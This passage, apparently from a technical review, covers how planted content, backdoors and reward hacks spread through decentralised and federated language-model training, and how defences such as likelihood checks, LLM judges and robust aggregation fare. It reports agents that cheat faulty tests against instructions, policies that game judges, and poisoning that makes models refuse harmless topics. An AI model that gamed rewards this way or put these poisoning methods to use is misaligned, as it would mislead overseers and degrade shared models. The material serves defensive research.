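In the controlled experiments, the team at first gave a small extra reward for correct formatting, which the verifiers needed to find the answer. They soon removed the reward because the correct format spread through the swarm almost immediately without it. The format was useful, but any other feature that regularly accompanied successful answers could have spread too.

### Why borrowed text teaches quickly

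Let $p$ be the probability that the receiving policy gives to a token in a borrowed completion, and $\hat{A}$ the completion's advantage. Before producing probabilities, the network computes a raw score for every possible token. The update pushes up the score of the token in the completion in proportion to

$$\hat{A}\,(1-p)$$

With an advantage of 1.73, a token the policy would have written 90% of the time gets a push of 0.17. A token it would have written once in 10,000 times gets a push of 1.73, ten times as much. These large pushes are rare in ordinary training because a policy seldom samples tokens to which it assigns such low probability, but such tokens can appear in every completion borrowed from other machines.

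This makes sharing a fast way to learn something new, but it can also harm performance when the models differ. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of different models on each other's completions to mathematics problems. One pair was Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, two versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model. With plain sharing, Qwen3-4B's average score over seven test sets fell from 63.5% before training to 58.3%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's fell from 78.9% to 69.1%. When Qwen3-4B trained alone, with a variant of GRPO, its average rose to 68.4%.

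These results look very different from those of SAPO, whose eight nodes started as identical copies. The training methods and tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot show that differences between the models caused the damage. But Zhang and colleagues got better results by correcting for which model had written each completion. Their method gives more weight to completions from stronger models and less to text the receiving model would have been unlikely to write. With this method, the two models reached 75.5% and 81.8%.

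To measure how unlikely a text is for the receiver, the method compares the probabilities that the two models give to it, averaged over its length:

$$s = \frac{\pi_{\text{receiver}}(y)^{1/L}}{\pi_{\text{sender}}(y)^{1/L}}$$

Here $y$ is the completion and $L$ is its number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues designed this for models that cooperate, and it would offer little protection against a short planted phrase. Suppose a 300-token completion contains a five-token phrase that the sender always writes. The receiver would write each of those five tokens with probability 1 in 10,000, and both models give the other tokens the same probabilities. The ratio is then $10^{-20/300} \approx 0.86$, so the completion keeps most of its weight.

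### Full reward for unwanted content

Blagoev and colleagues ran the main experiments on planted content. They released their paper in November 2025, and it appeared in the Findings of ACL, a peer-reviewed venue, in July 2026. Two of the three authors work at Gensyn, which develops RL Swarm.

The attacks rely on the gap between what a verifier checks and what the policy learns. A typical verifier for mathematics checks only that the right answer appears in the right place, but GRPO reinforces every token of a successful completion, including any false statement or irrelevant phrase.

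The strength of that reinforcement depends partly on how the nodes divide the prompts. In "horizontal" sharing, all nodes answer the same prompts, and each contributes a few completions to every group. In "vertical" sharing, each node picks its own prompts and writes all the completions for each. SAPO is vertical, because a node borrows a question together with all eight of the sender's completions.

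With horizontal sharing, planted completions compete with honest answers to the same question. Suppose they make up a share $f$ of the group and all earn a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. Multiplying their advantage by their share gives their total push:

$$f \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} = \sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

If a quarter of the group is planted, the push is 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.5. If only 5% is planted, it is 0.22. Correct honest completions reduce the push because they raise the group's average reward. With a quarter of the group planted, it falls from 0.43 to 0.23 if 40% of the honest completions are correct, and to about 0.1 if 80% are. Planted content should therefore spread most easily early in training or on hard questions, when honest nodes seldom succeed.

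With vertical sharing, the honest nodes' answers are in other groups, so they cannot reduce the advantage of a planted completion. This is consistent with Blagoev and colleagues' finding that the horizontal attack failed when the attacker's share of the completions was very low, while the vertical attack lost little of its effect. In INTELLECT-2, each contributor also writes a whole group, but the organisers assign the prompts, so a contributor has less control over what it can plant and where.

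### What honest models learned

The main experiments used four nodes, one of them malicious, and models with 1.5 billion parameters. Each iteration used 32 prompts, with 12 completions per prompt. In horizontal runs, each node generated three of the 12 completions for every prompt. In vertical runs, each node generated all 12 completions for eight of the prompts. The tasks were school mathematics problems and mathematical questions that the model had to answer with a Python program. The researchers ran each experiment for 100 iterations and repeated it five times.

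The planted content was an irrelevant phrase, a false equation (2 + 2 = 5), an import of an outside code library, or needlessly long reasoning. The library represented one that an attacker might own and later fill with harmful code. In every case, the planted completions still earned the full reward.

| Planted content | Sharing | Effect on honest models | Token-likelihood check | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
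| Irrelevant phrase | Horizontal | In nearly 100% of completions within about 40 iterations | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| False equation | Vertical | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Took effect until about iteration 50, then faded |
| Code import | Horizontal | Just over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Long reasoning | Vertical | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

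The honest models did not simply memorise the planted text. In the first 15 iterations, they often wrote phrases that differed from the planted one by a word or two. Some claimed that 2 and 2 make 3, which the researchers did not count as a success. Models that had learned the code import sometimes tried to use functions that the outside library did not contain. The figure for the import is lower than the others partly because many programs did not need the library.

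The false equation sharply reduced the honest models' accuracy on unseen questions that naturally called for adding or multiplying 2 and 2. Training did not correct the error, even though wrong answers earned nothing. Every iteration brought new planted solutions that stated the false equation and still gave the right answer, and these successes seem to have outweighed the models' own failures.

The phrase had no such drawback. The honest models' training reward fell only slightly while the phrase spread, but fell more clearly during the code attack. Someone watching only the average reward could easily have missed the phrase.

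The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, where uptake passed 50% after 20 iterations. Most took longer to succeed than on the smaller models, as expected if better honest answers dilute the planted ones. The researchers also tried withholding the reference answers from participants, but the two attacks they tested, the phrase and the long reasoning, worked about as well as before because participants could usually work out the answers themselves.

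A quarter of the network is a large share for one attacker. In a swarm of thousands, a single node that others sample at random would supply only a tiny fraction of their training data. But the attack depends on the share of completions rather than the number of nodes, and one person could run hundreds of nodes if joining is free. Honest nodes also spread the phrase once they have learned it. In their account for a general audience, Blagoev and colleagues describe the phrase spreading almost completely within 20 rounds, faster than the 40 iterations in the paper.

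### Defences and their costs

Blagoev and colleagues tested a defence that penalises the policy for moving far from its starting point. GRPO originally included this penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but many recent systems leave it out. At weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty hardly slowed the spread of the phrase and made ordinary training worse.

A penalty on the average per-token divergence from the starting model does little to discourage a short phrase. Suppose a policy has learned to write five tokens, each of which the starting model would have written once in 10,000 times. Each token adds $\ln(10{,}000) \approx 9.2$ to the divergence, for a total of 46. Averaged over a completion of 300 tokens, this is 0.15, and a penalty weight of 0.1 reduces it to 0.015. The advantage of a successful completion is often above 1, so a penalty heavy enough to suppress the phrase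 would also suppress most useful learning.

Blagoev and colleagues also considered discarding completions whose rewards stand out from the rest, as some federated systems do with unusual updates. They rejected the idea because early in training the policy needs to learn from rare successes.

The token-likelihood check, called the "logit defence", works better. In the experiments, nodes generated text by choosing each token from the model's 50 most likely. If all nodes have the same model, a receiver can run a completion through its own copy and reject it if any token falls outside the top 50. This requires a single pass through the model, which takes much less computation than generating the text.

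The check stopped the phrase and the code import but could not stop the long reasoning, because the trained model itself had written it. The false equation also got through, probably because "5" is among the 50 likeliest continuations after "2 + 2 =", even for a model that can add correctly. In the blog account, Blagoev and colleagues say that about 20% of false equations were detected.

The check also has to be in place from the beginning, because once a policy has learned the phrase, the phrase's tokens are among the most likely and will pass. The check cannot work in a swarm like SAPO's, where models can differ, because a receiver would need a copy of every sender's model. Even with identical models, completions that arrive late come from older weights, so the receiver would have to keep those weights too. If the computation is exactly reproducible, a receiver could also confirm that the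 model produced the text.

For mixed networks, the team tried a 14-billion-parameter LLM judge. It read each completion sentence by sentence, wrote criticisms, and then accepted or rejected the completion. A rejection set the reward to zero. The judge could only remove reward that the verifier had given, so fooling the judge alone gained nothing. In Huang and colleagues' maths system, by contrast, a judge rechecked answers that the program had rejected, so a policy only had to fool the judge.

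The researchers also tested several versions of the judge on 100 planted completions of each of two kinds, and on correct solutions from the dataset:

| Judge | Accepted with planted phrase | Accepted with false equation | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, written reasoning | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% |
| 14B, verdict only | 86% | 19.44% | 95% |
| 7B, written reasoning | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% |
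| 32B, written reasoning | 37% | 1.23% | 96% |

Written reasoning helped the 14-billion-parameter judge a great deal. Huang and colleagues suspected that it makes a judge easier to manipulate, but their judge only had to compare a final answer with the reference, while this one had to find a flaw anywhere in the text. The largest judge was best at catching false equations but missed over a third of the phrases, often without mentioning them in its reasoning. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models concentrate on the task and ignore irrelevant additions.

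However, the best version rejected about a quarter of the honest solutions. When the judge rejects a correct solution, training makes the model less likely to produce it, just as it would for a wrong one.

The trade may still be worthwhile. Suppose a group has three planted completions and four correct honest ones, so 43% of the rewarded completions are planted. With the reasoning judge, an average of 0.11 planted and 3.0 honest completions would still earn a reward, and the planted share would fall to about 4%. With the verdict-only version, the share would still be 40%. However, the judge is about nine times the size of the models in training, so it would be hard to run on the laptops in an open swarm.

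Low acceptance rates did not stop the false equation immediately. The malicious node supplied 96 completions in each iteration, so if all of them contained the equation, an acceptance rate of 1.54% would let through about 1.5 per iteration. When a single completion in a group of 12 earns a reward, its advantage is 3.32. An advantage that large may have been enough to teach the models the equation while they were still poor at the task. Later, the honest models' own wrong answers would have counted against the equation, which could explain why it faded after iteration 50.

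The evidence on code is less certain. In the blog account, Blagoev and colleagues write that they did not successfully use the judge on code because code is hard to assess, but the full paper reports that the judge stopped the code import completely. No test included an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it, for instance by addressing the judge directly. Neither defence can tell needlessly long reasoning from reasoning that has to be long. The researchers suggest a length limit for each task, but this would also cut off some honest attempts at hard problems.

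### When the trained models are the judges

Running a separate judge takes a lot of compute, so Blagoev and colleagues also had the honest models judge incoming completions. This failed to stop the false equation. At first, the models were so weak that they seldom produced a readable verdict, and in every run they eventually accepted every completion.

The researchers explain this by splitting the process into two actions, in which a node first obtains a completion and then accepts or rejects it. The reward depends on whether the completion solves the problem. The node gets no reward for rejecting a planted completion, and rejecting one with a correct answer turns a reward of 1 into 0. A policy that maximises this reward should therefore accept everything that scores well.

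Rewarding correct verdicts would require someone to know which completions are planted, and a node that knew this would not need the judge. Organisers could mix in test completions whose status they know and reward the models for judging those correctly. But the models would learn to recognise only the kinds of planted content the organisers had thought of, and an open swarm may have no organisers that every node trusts.

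Blagoev and colleagues would prefer to reward individual tokens, so that a model could learn from a good solution without learning the phrase inside it. They consider this impractical for now because assessing every token would require a model that is already good at the task.

### Copying without training

An exploit that one node discovers by accident could spread the same way as planted content, but no experiment has yet tracked one through a swarm of models that train on each other's completions. The closest evidence comes from AI agents that read each other's work while their weights stay fixed.

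Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and instructed them not to write code just to get past it. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke this rule. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

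In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. GRPO makes a rejected completion less likely if other completions in its group succeed, but an agent that reads a rejected cheat still learns how it works.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Honest agents' warnings that the test was faulty held the final share to 12%.

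*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes cheating that began in training. The researchers trained models with GRPO against a test program that submitted code could bypass. They then showed these models' code to untrained agents as examples from other tasks. With ten examples from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the bypass in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and OpenAI's models often did, so the ranking of models seems to depend on the set-up.

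Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's passing submissions. Over the full set of tasks, correct solutions generally diluted the bypass. On hard tasks, where correct solutions were scarce, the bypass persisted in several chains after its original source had left, and in some it became more common. Exploits in GRPO also spread most when correct solutions are rare.

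This kind of copying could matter in swarms like the one the RL Swarm documentation describes, where nodes read each other's answers before writing their own. A node might copy an exploit from a peer's answer, earn a reward for it and then learn it through training. But the small models that volunteers run may be poor at copying exploits. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter coding model copied the bypass in at most 0.4% of submissions.

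### A calculation for eight nodes

Exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits in a training step, can be used to estimate how an exploit might spread through training. The following calculation is an untested illustration. It combines SAPO's half-and-half sharing with figures from *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, where 1.92 was the lowest exposure of any pattern that a policy exploited in the main runs.

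Suppose eight nodes use the same LLM judge, which accepts a certain empty reply 60% of the time. In each step, every node trains on 256 completions, of which it writes 128 and borrows 128 evenly from the other seven nodes. One node, the source, produces the empty reply 4% of the time, and the others never do. Each of the other seven borrows 128/7 ≈ 18.3 completions a step from the source. Their exposure is therefore

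$$\frac{128}{7} \times 0.04 \times 0.60 \approx 0.44$$

This is well below 1.92. The source's exposure is 128 × 0.04 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1, from its own completions alone, so it could well learn to exploit the judge. If it did, and came to produce the empty reply 80% of the time, the exposure of the other seven would rise to

$$\frac{128}{7} \times 0.80 \times 0.60 \approx 8.8$$

They would pass 1.92 once the source produced the reply about 17.5% of the time. In the main runs of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, policies collected between 234 and 804 rewarded examples of a pattern before they began to exploit it. At 8.8 examples a step, the seven nodes would collect that many in about 27 to 92 steps. At 0.44 a step, they would need more than 500 steps to collect even 234.

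Sharing would also slow the source down, because half of its training data would come from nodes without the exploit. Its exposure would be 3.1, compared with 6.1 if it trained alone. But an exploit can spread after only one node finds it. If each of eight nodes independently had a 5% chance of finding an exploit during a run, the chance that at least one would find it would be 34%.

The weakest assumption is that an exploit received from another machine changes a policy as much as one the policy generated itself. Under plain GRPO, a received exploit might change the policy more, because the policy would assign its tokens a low probability and so get a larger update from them. A correction such as Zhang and colleagues' would reduce this effect. The threshold of 1.92 comes from policies that generated all of their own completions and had learned the patterns in an earlier fine-tuning stage.

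Exposure also counts rewarded completions but does not measure how much each one changes the policy. In SAPO, a borrowed exploit arrives in a group of completions that the source wrote, and its advantage depends on the rest of that group. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of the source's other completions, as it might on hard problems. When the source writes the empty reply 4% of the time, the judge accepts about 22% of the group on average, and an empty reply has an average advantage of about 0.87. When the source writes it 80% of the time, the judge accepts 52% of the group, and the average advantage falls to 0.15. The total push on each other node would then rise a little more than threefold, while its exposure rises twentyfold.

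If all eight nodes instead answered the same prompts, each contributing one completion to a group of eight, the source's empty replies would be compared mainly with the other nodes' failures. The empty replies' average advantage would then be about 0.79, even with the source at 80%. Horizontal sharing dilutes planted content when honest nodes usually succeed, but it could help an exploit spread on hard problems.

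The result depends most directly on the nodes having the same judge. If the other seven used a judge that accepted the empty reply only 5% of the time, their exposure would be 0.73 even with the source at 80%. They would also mostly learn to avoid the reply, because their judge would reject it more often than the completions around it. With verifiers that check for a correct answer, like those in SAPO's experiments, an empty reply would earn no reward.

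A direct test would take fairly little compute with models of this size. Researchers could fine-tune one of eight nodes to occasionally produce a known exploit, give all eight the same flawed judge, and compare how often the other seven learn the exploit with and without sharing completions.

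## How errors spread through a shared reward model or pooled preferences

Nodes can learn the same exploit without exchanging any completions if the same evaluator scores them all. Each policy is trained against that evaluator, so a weakness that one policy exploits is open to all the others.

Nodes that share a reward model cannot detect its errors by comparing scores. If the model gives a wrong answer a score of 0.9 on one node, a second node that scores the same answer will also get 0.9. Their agreement shows that both nodes ran the model correctly, but not that the score is right. Validators that recompute a contributor's rewards, as in grail-v0, miss these errors for the same reason.

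Sharing an evaluator also makes it more likely that most nodes will be affected by a flaw at once. Suppose any evaluator has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If eight nodes each have their own evaluator and the flaws are independent, an average of 0.4 nodes will have a flawed one, and the chance that five or more do is about 1 in 65,000. With one shared evaluator, the average is still 0.4, but there is a 5% chance that all eight nodes are affected. Real evaluators often share flaws, so using separate ones would offer less protection than this example suggests.

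### The frozen evaluator in CodeZero

Gensyn's RL Swarm used to set mathematics and logic puzzles, whose answers a program could check. According to Gensyn's *How It Works*, the coding environment CodeZero replaced them on 12 November 2025. Checking code properly means running it, which is risky when the code comes from strangers, so CodeZero instead has a language model estimate whether a program would pass its tests.

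Gensyn's *CodeZero* documentation describes three roles. Proposers write problems and unit tests, solvers attempt the problems and train with GRPO, and evaluators assign the rewards. The evaluators are "frozen", meaning their weights don't change during training. The reward combines the evaluator's prediction of correctness with scores for the code's structure and formatting. According to the *RL Swarm* repository, volunteers run only solvers.

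Gensyn's documentation lists the evaluator as a version of Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters, but its repository lists a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion. In either case, the whole swarm uses the same evaluator model. Gensyn's *CodeZero* announcement refers to a "local model", which suggests that each node runs its own copy. That would remove the need to trust a central scoring server, but every copy would make the same mistakes.

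A frozen evaluator's standard cannot drift during the run. But training changes the programs that solvers submit, so its overall false-positive rate can still rise, and organisers would need to repeat their audits on recent submissions. Any flaw also lasts for the whole run unless they replace the evaluator. Both of the named models are public, so a participant could look for flaws privately before submitting anything.

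The proposers might make an exploit more rewarding. They raise the difficulty when the evaluator judges that solvers have succeeded, so solvers that learned to fool the evaluator would get harder problems. Honest solutions would become rarer, and an accepted exploit would earn a larger advantage. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, policies exploited their judges only on hard problems. Nobody has tested whether CodeZero's loop behaves this way.

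Marks for structure and formatting can also dominate the advantages when every program in a group is wrong. Suppose correctness is worth 0.6, structure 0.2 and formatting 0.2, and a group has eight wrong programs. Six have good structure and formatting and score 0.4, while two have good structure but poor formatting and score 0.2. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the first six get an advantage of 0.58 and the other two get −1.73. The advantages would be the same if six programs were correct and two were wrong. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so giving formatting a small weight does not reduce its effect when nothing else varies.

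The documentation gives no false-positive rate for the evaluator, so it is hard to say how serious these risks are. Huang and colleagues' policy did exploit a fine-tuned judge with 1.5 billion parameters, even though that judge had the easier task of comparing a final answer with a known one.

### How pooling loses a minority's preference

Participants can also train a shared evaluator together. In Wu and colleagues' federated system, each client trains a binary selector on their own preferences, and the server averages the weights. The team chose a selector because it needs less computation on a client's device than a conventional reward model. A reward model has to process the preferred and rejected replies separately and keep both calculations in memory, whereas a selector processes both replies together and outputs one choice.

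The basic version, which Wu and colleagues call FedBis, trains a single selector to minimise

$$F(\phi) = \sum_{m} p_m F_m(\phi)$$

$\phi$ is the selector's parameters, $p_m$ is the weight given to client $m$, and $F_m$ is the selector's average error on that client's choices. A selector can reach a low total error by fitting most clients well, even if it fits a few badly.

Suppose 100 clients compare replies that use a table with replies that give the same facts in plain sentences. Eighty of them choose the table 90% of the time. The other twenty use screen readers, which often handle tables badly, and choose the plain reply 90% of the time. If all clients are weighted equally, the selector that best fits their choices gives the table a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

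The minority still has some influence on this figure, but loses it when the server labels its own pairs of replies, because the server marks as preferred whichever reply the selector rates as more likely to win.

| Stage | Share of choices that favour the table |
|---|---|
| The 80 clients in the majority | 90% |
| The 20 clients in the minority | 10% |
| The pooled selector's probability | 74% |
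| The server's labels | 100% |

Labelling 26% of the pairs the other way would preserve some of the minority's preference in the data but would have little effect on the trained policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 74–26 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of a table over a plain reply by $e^{10.5}$, or about 35,000, so it would almost never write the plain reply.

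The selector also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn different preferences for different groups if their prompts differ. If the twenty clients mentioned their screen readers, it could select plain replies for those prompts and tables for others. It fails to learn their preference only when nothing in the prompt identifies them.

### Grouping clients who agree

Wu and colleagues' second method, FedBiscuit, trains several selectors, each on a group of clients with similar preferences. It first trains each selector for 50 rounds on randomly chosen clients, which makes the selectors slightly different. The server then sends all the selectors to every client. Each client tests them on a held-out part of its own choices and reports their errors. The server puts each client in the group whose selector had the lowest error, then moves some clients to their next-best group until the groups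 are equal in size. It repeats the grouping at intervals because the selectors keep changing.

Each selector votes on every new pair, and the server uses the majority vote as the label. Wu and colleagues used three or five selectors because an odd number prevents ties. The selectors share one base model to save memory and differ only in small sets of added weights.

The vote discards the screen-reader users' preference even when grouping preserves it in one selector. With three selectors, each group has about 33 clients. If all twenty screen-reader users end up in the same group, they make up about 60% of it and its selector learns to prefer plain replies, but the other two selectors outvote it. With five selectors, the twenty users could fill a whole group, and their selector would still lose by four votes to one.

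The experiments do not show a consistent benefit from grouping. On the summarising task, an LLM judge compared the trained model's summaries with human ones. The untrained Gemma-2B model won 67.3% of these comparisons, and training raised this to:

| Model behind the selectors | One selector | Three selectors | Five selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
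| Gemma, 2 billion | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% |

Wu and colleagues note that the labellers for this dataset met regularly to agree on standards, so there was little disagreement for grouping to handle. Grouping often did better on the question-answering task, where the clients were more varied, but the differences were small. With one set of prompts, for example, a LLaMA-2 model trained with three selectors had a win rate of 5.63% against GPT-4, compared with 5.25% for one selector, and both figures have a margin of about 0.3 points.

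These tests could not have detected whether a minority's preferences were lost, because an outside LLM judged the quality of the replies and nobody checked whether they matched individual clients' preferences. The tests are also weak evidence about reward hacking, which FedBiscuit is meant to reduce. Wu and colleagues saved the model after each of three passes through the training data and reported the best version, so a late decline in quality would not appear in the results.

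Their main experiments had no malicious clients, but such clients could exploit the grouping. The server relies on the errors that clients report, so clients could choose their group by lying. If each selector sides with the majority of its group, an attacker needs 34 clients to control the vote among 100 clients in three groups, with 17 in each of two groups. In a simple majority vote, the attacker would need 51.

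### What corrupted clients achieve

Even with honest grouping, the server has to accept updates computed from data it cannot see. A client can corrupt its update by training on bad data or by changing the training procedure. Raters may have a financial reason to misreport their preferences, but a federated client also controls the computation that turns preferences into model weights.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, studied attacks that make a language model refuse questions about one harmless topic, such as a political party or a profession. In a federated system, a malicious client can train on made-up refusals. It can also change its training objective so that mistakes on the targeted topic count for more. The researchers report that one malicious client was enough to make the shared model refuse these questions.

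The damage is narrow enough to escape notice. When Al Mamun and colleagues attacked individual models outside a federated system, the models refused up to about 90% of questions on the targeted topics but only around 2% of unrelated ones. An aligned model can already refuse requests, so training it to refuse one more topic takes only a small change to its weights. The researchers report that the federated attack got past several filters designed to catch unusual updates.

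The study used supervised tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written answers. Corrupted preferences work less directly because they change the evaluator first. For the policy to learn to refuse, it must already refuse sometimes, and the evaluator must prefer those refusals to the policy's other replies. The study's refusal rates therefore cannot be applied to reward learning. But a server that pools selectors has the same problem as the study's server, since both combine weight changes from language models without access to the data behind them.

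Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested both kinds of training together. They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Here, the phrase was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. They poisoned the supervised examples, the later preference data, or both, in tests on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

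Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse was enough to plant a backdoor. Before preference training, the model complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. After training with PPO on clean preferences, it complied with almost none, so the backdoor seemed to be gone. Flipping 5% of the reward model's preference pairs also had little effect by itself, but when the researchers combined the two attacks, the backdoor survived.

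A plausible explanation is exposure, which depends on both the policy and the evaluator. The poisoned examples introduced the behaviour that the poisoned preferences rewarded. If an organiser had tested either dataset alone, the attack would have looked harmless. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion". It is especially concerning when different parties supply the starting model and the preferences, because each may check only its own part.

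DPO, which Wu and colleagues use in their last stage, was easier to attack. Flipping 2% of the DPO pairs, without any other poisoning, made the smallest model comply with every triggered request. When 0.5% of the refusal examples were also poisoned, flipping 1% of the pairs or fewer had nearly the same effect.

However, the policy in these experiments trained on prompts from the poisoned preference data, including prompts with the trigger. In Wu and colleagues' system, the server supplies the policy's training prompts. A corrupted selector might favour harmful replies to prompts with the trigger, but the policy could learn this only if the server's prompts included the trigger. A bias towards a brand or an opinion would be easier to pass on because it can affect ordinary prompts. The experiments also used a centralised system and did not include GRPO, which Sanderson and colleagues consider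 robust to poisoned preferences in that setting.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

A server can limit a malicious client's influence by replacing the plain average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose four honest clients send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for the same weight, and a malicious client sends −10. The average is −1.14, so the malicious client has reversed the direction of the update.

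The median of the five values is 1.0. A trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which also gives 1.0. The server applies either rule to each weight separately.

Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates. Each client's update $u_i$ gets the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to $u_i$, $n$ is the number of updates, and $f$ is the number of malicious ones the server wants to tolerate. The server keeps the update with the lowest score. In the example, $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, so each score depends on the two nearest neighbours. The value 1.0 scores 0.02 and wins, while −10 scores about 240. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

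These rules work best against crude attacks. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, tested them on a simulated federation of ten clients. The honest clients fine-tuned a model on ordinary conversations, and the malicious ones used harmful questions and answers. This was again supervised tuning. With only two malicious clients, plain averaging lowered the model's safety score from 90.8 to 60.8 on one combination of datasets. The score comes from a pattern-matching check of replies to harmful requests, and higher scores are safer. With three malicious clients, the results for two combinations were:

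| Method | Honest clients use LMSYS-Chat | Honest clients use WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no malicious clients | 90.8 | 84.8 |
| Plain average | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 46.0 |
| Safe-FedLLM, "shadow" version | 91.9 | 79.4 |

Across four combinations of datasets, none of the seven existing defences scored above 62, and every version of Safe-FedLLM scored at least 79.

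The standard rules were at a disadvantage in this set-up because the server used only three of the ten clients, chosen at random, in each round. In 22 of the 120 possible selections, or 18%, at least two of the three were malicious, and the median then follows the attackers' updates. Krum's guarantee requires at least five updates to tolerate even one malicious client. Larger samples would help. If 30% of a large pool is malicious, the chance of a malicious majority is about 16% with five clients a round and 5% with ten. Wu and colleagues used five and ten clients a round, so small samples are not unusual.

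Safe-FedLLM uses a probe, a simple classifier that Tao and colleagues trained beforehand on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. The probe examines part of each update and estimates the probability that the update is malicious. The server then weights each client by a security factor, which is lower for more suspicious clients. Suppose three clients have equal amounts of data and security factors of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05. The third client's share of the combined update falls from 33% to 0.05/1.90 = 2.6%. If the average factor in a round is below 0.2, the server skips the round.

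The comparison also favoured the probe, because it had learned from the same sources of harmful data that the attackers used. Tao and colleagues note that a probe may not work on a different base model and that clients must start from the same random seed. Two of the three versions became less precise as training went on. The shadow version avoids this by having each client train a second set of added weights just for the check, which doubles the number of weights they train.

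### Separately trained policies

In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) tested attacks on reinforcement learning, though not on language models. Their agents learned simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a simulated spacecraft. The default setup had 30 agents, nine of them malicious. Each agent learned from its own attempts and sent updates to a server.

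The researchers designed an attack that turns the combined update away from its original direction. Earlier attacks had mostly tried to maximise the change in its size or individual weights. Under the new attack, the reward on the landing task with median aggregation fell from 219.3 to −33.3. On the pole-balancing task, the reward with FedPG-BR, a rule designed for federated reinforcement learning, fell from 500 to 101.4. The attacker in these tests knew the aggregation rule and every agent's update. When it knew only the malicious agents' updates, the reward with FedPG-BR still fell to 242.6.

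Fang and colleagues' defence divides the agents into groups by a hash of each agent's ID and trains a separate policy in each group. At each step, every policy proposes an action and the system takes the most common one. With five groups, FedPG-BR kept its full reward of 500 under the new attack. The defence also worked on the pole-balancing task when 40% of the agents were malicious.

The method comes with a proof. A malicious agent can corrupt at most one group, so it can change at most one vote. If $v(x)$ policies choose the most popular action and $v(y)$ choose the runner-up, the choice stays the same as long as the number of malicious agents is no more than

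$$n' = \left\lfloor \frac{v(x) - v(y) - \mathbb{1}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

With five groups, this guarantee covers at most two malicious agents, even when all five policies agree. The experiments had nine, so the proof does not explain their success. If the groups were of equal size, they would have averaged nearly two malicious agents each, and most or all would have had at least one. The rule used within each group must therefore have provided much of the protection. Plain averaging remained vulnerable even with the groups and the vote.

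Voting suits a choice between a few actions, but two language models seldom write the same completion, so voting is easier to apply to an evaluator that only answers A or B, like Wu and colleagues' selectors. If the server divided 200 clients into 41 groups by hash, trained a selector on each group, and all 41 selectors agreed on a pair, up to 20 malicious clients could not change the result. But each selector would learn from only about five clients. The guarantee is also weakest on questions where honest clients disagree. If the vote were 30 to 11, it would cover only nine malicious clients.

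### Why honest minorities look like attackers

Most robust rules discount updates that are far from the rest. Tao and colleagues note that many defences assume that honest updates lie close together or that malicious ones clearly stand out. Such assumptions are more reasonable when all agents are learning the same task, such as balancing a pole. People with different preferences can send very different updates even when none of them is malicious or mistaken.

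Ten clients might send updates to a weight that makes the selector favour tables, with eight sending about +1 and two screen-reader users sending about −1. The plain average is about 0.6, so the two clients reduce the change by 40%. The median and a trimmed mean that removes two values from each end are both about 1, and Krum selects an update from the majority. Each rule would give the same result if the two clients were saboteurs who sent the same numbers.

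Better tuning cannot remove this conflict, because a rule that gives the same result whatever any two of the ten clients send also ignores what two honest clients want. Similarly, Fang and colleagues note that their proof also covers honest agents that happen to behave like malicious ones, provided the two kinds together stay below the limit. This is an advantage on the pole-balancing task, where an honest agent's bad update is still wrong. With preferences, the same guarantee would keep people who merely disagree from affecting the result.

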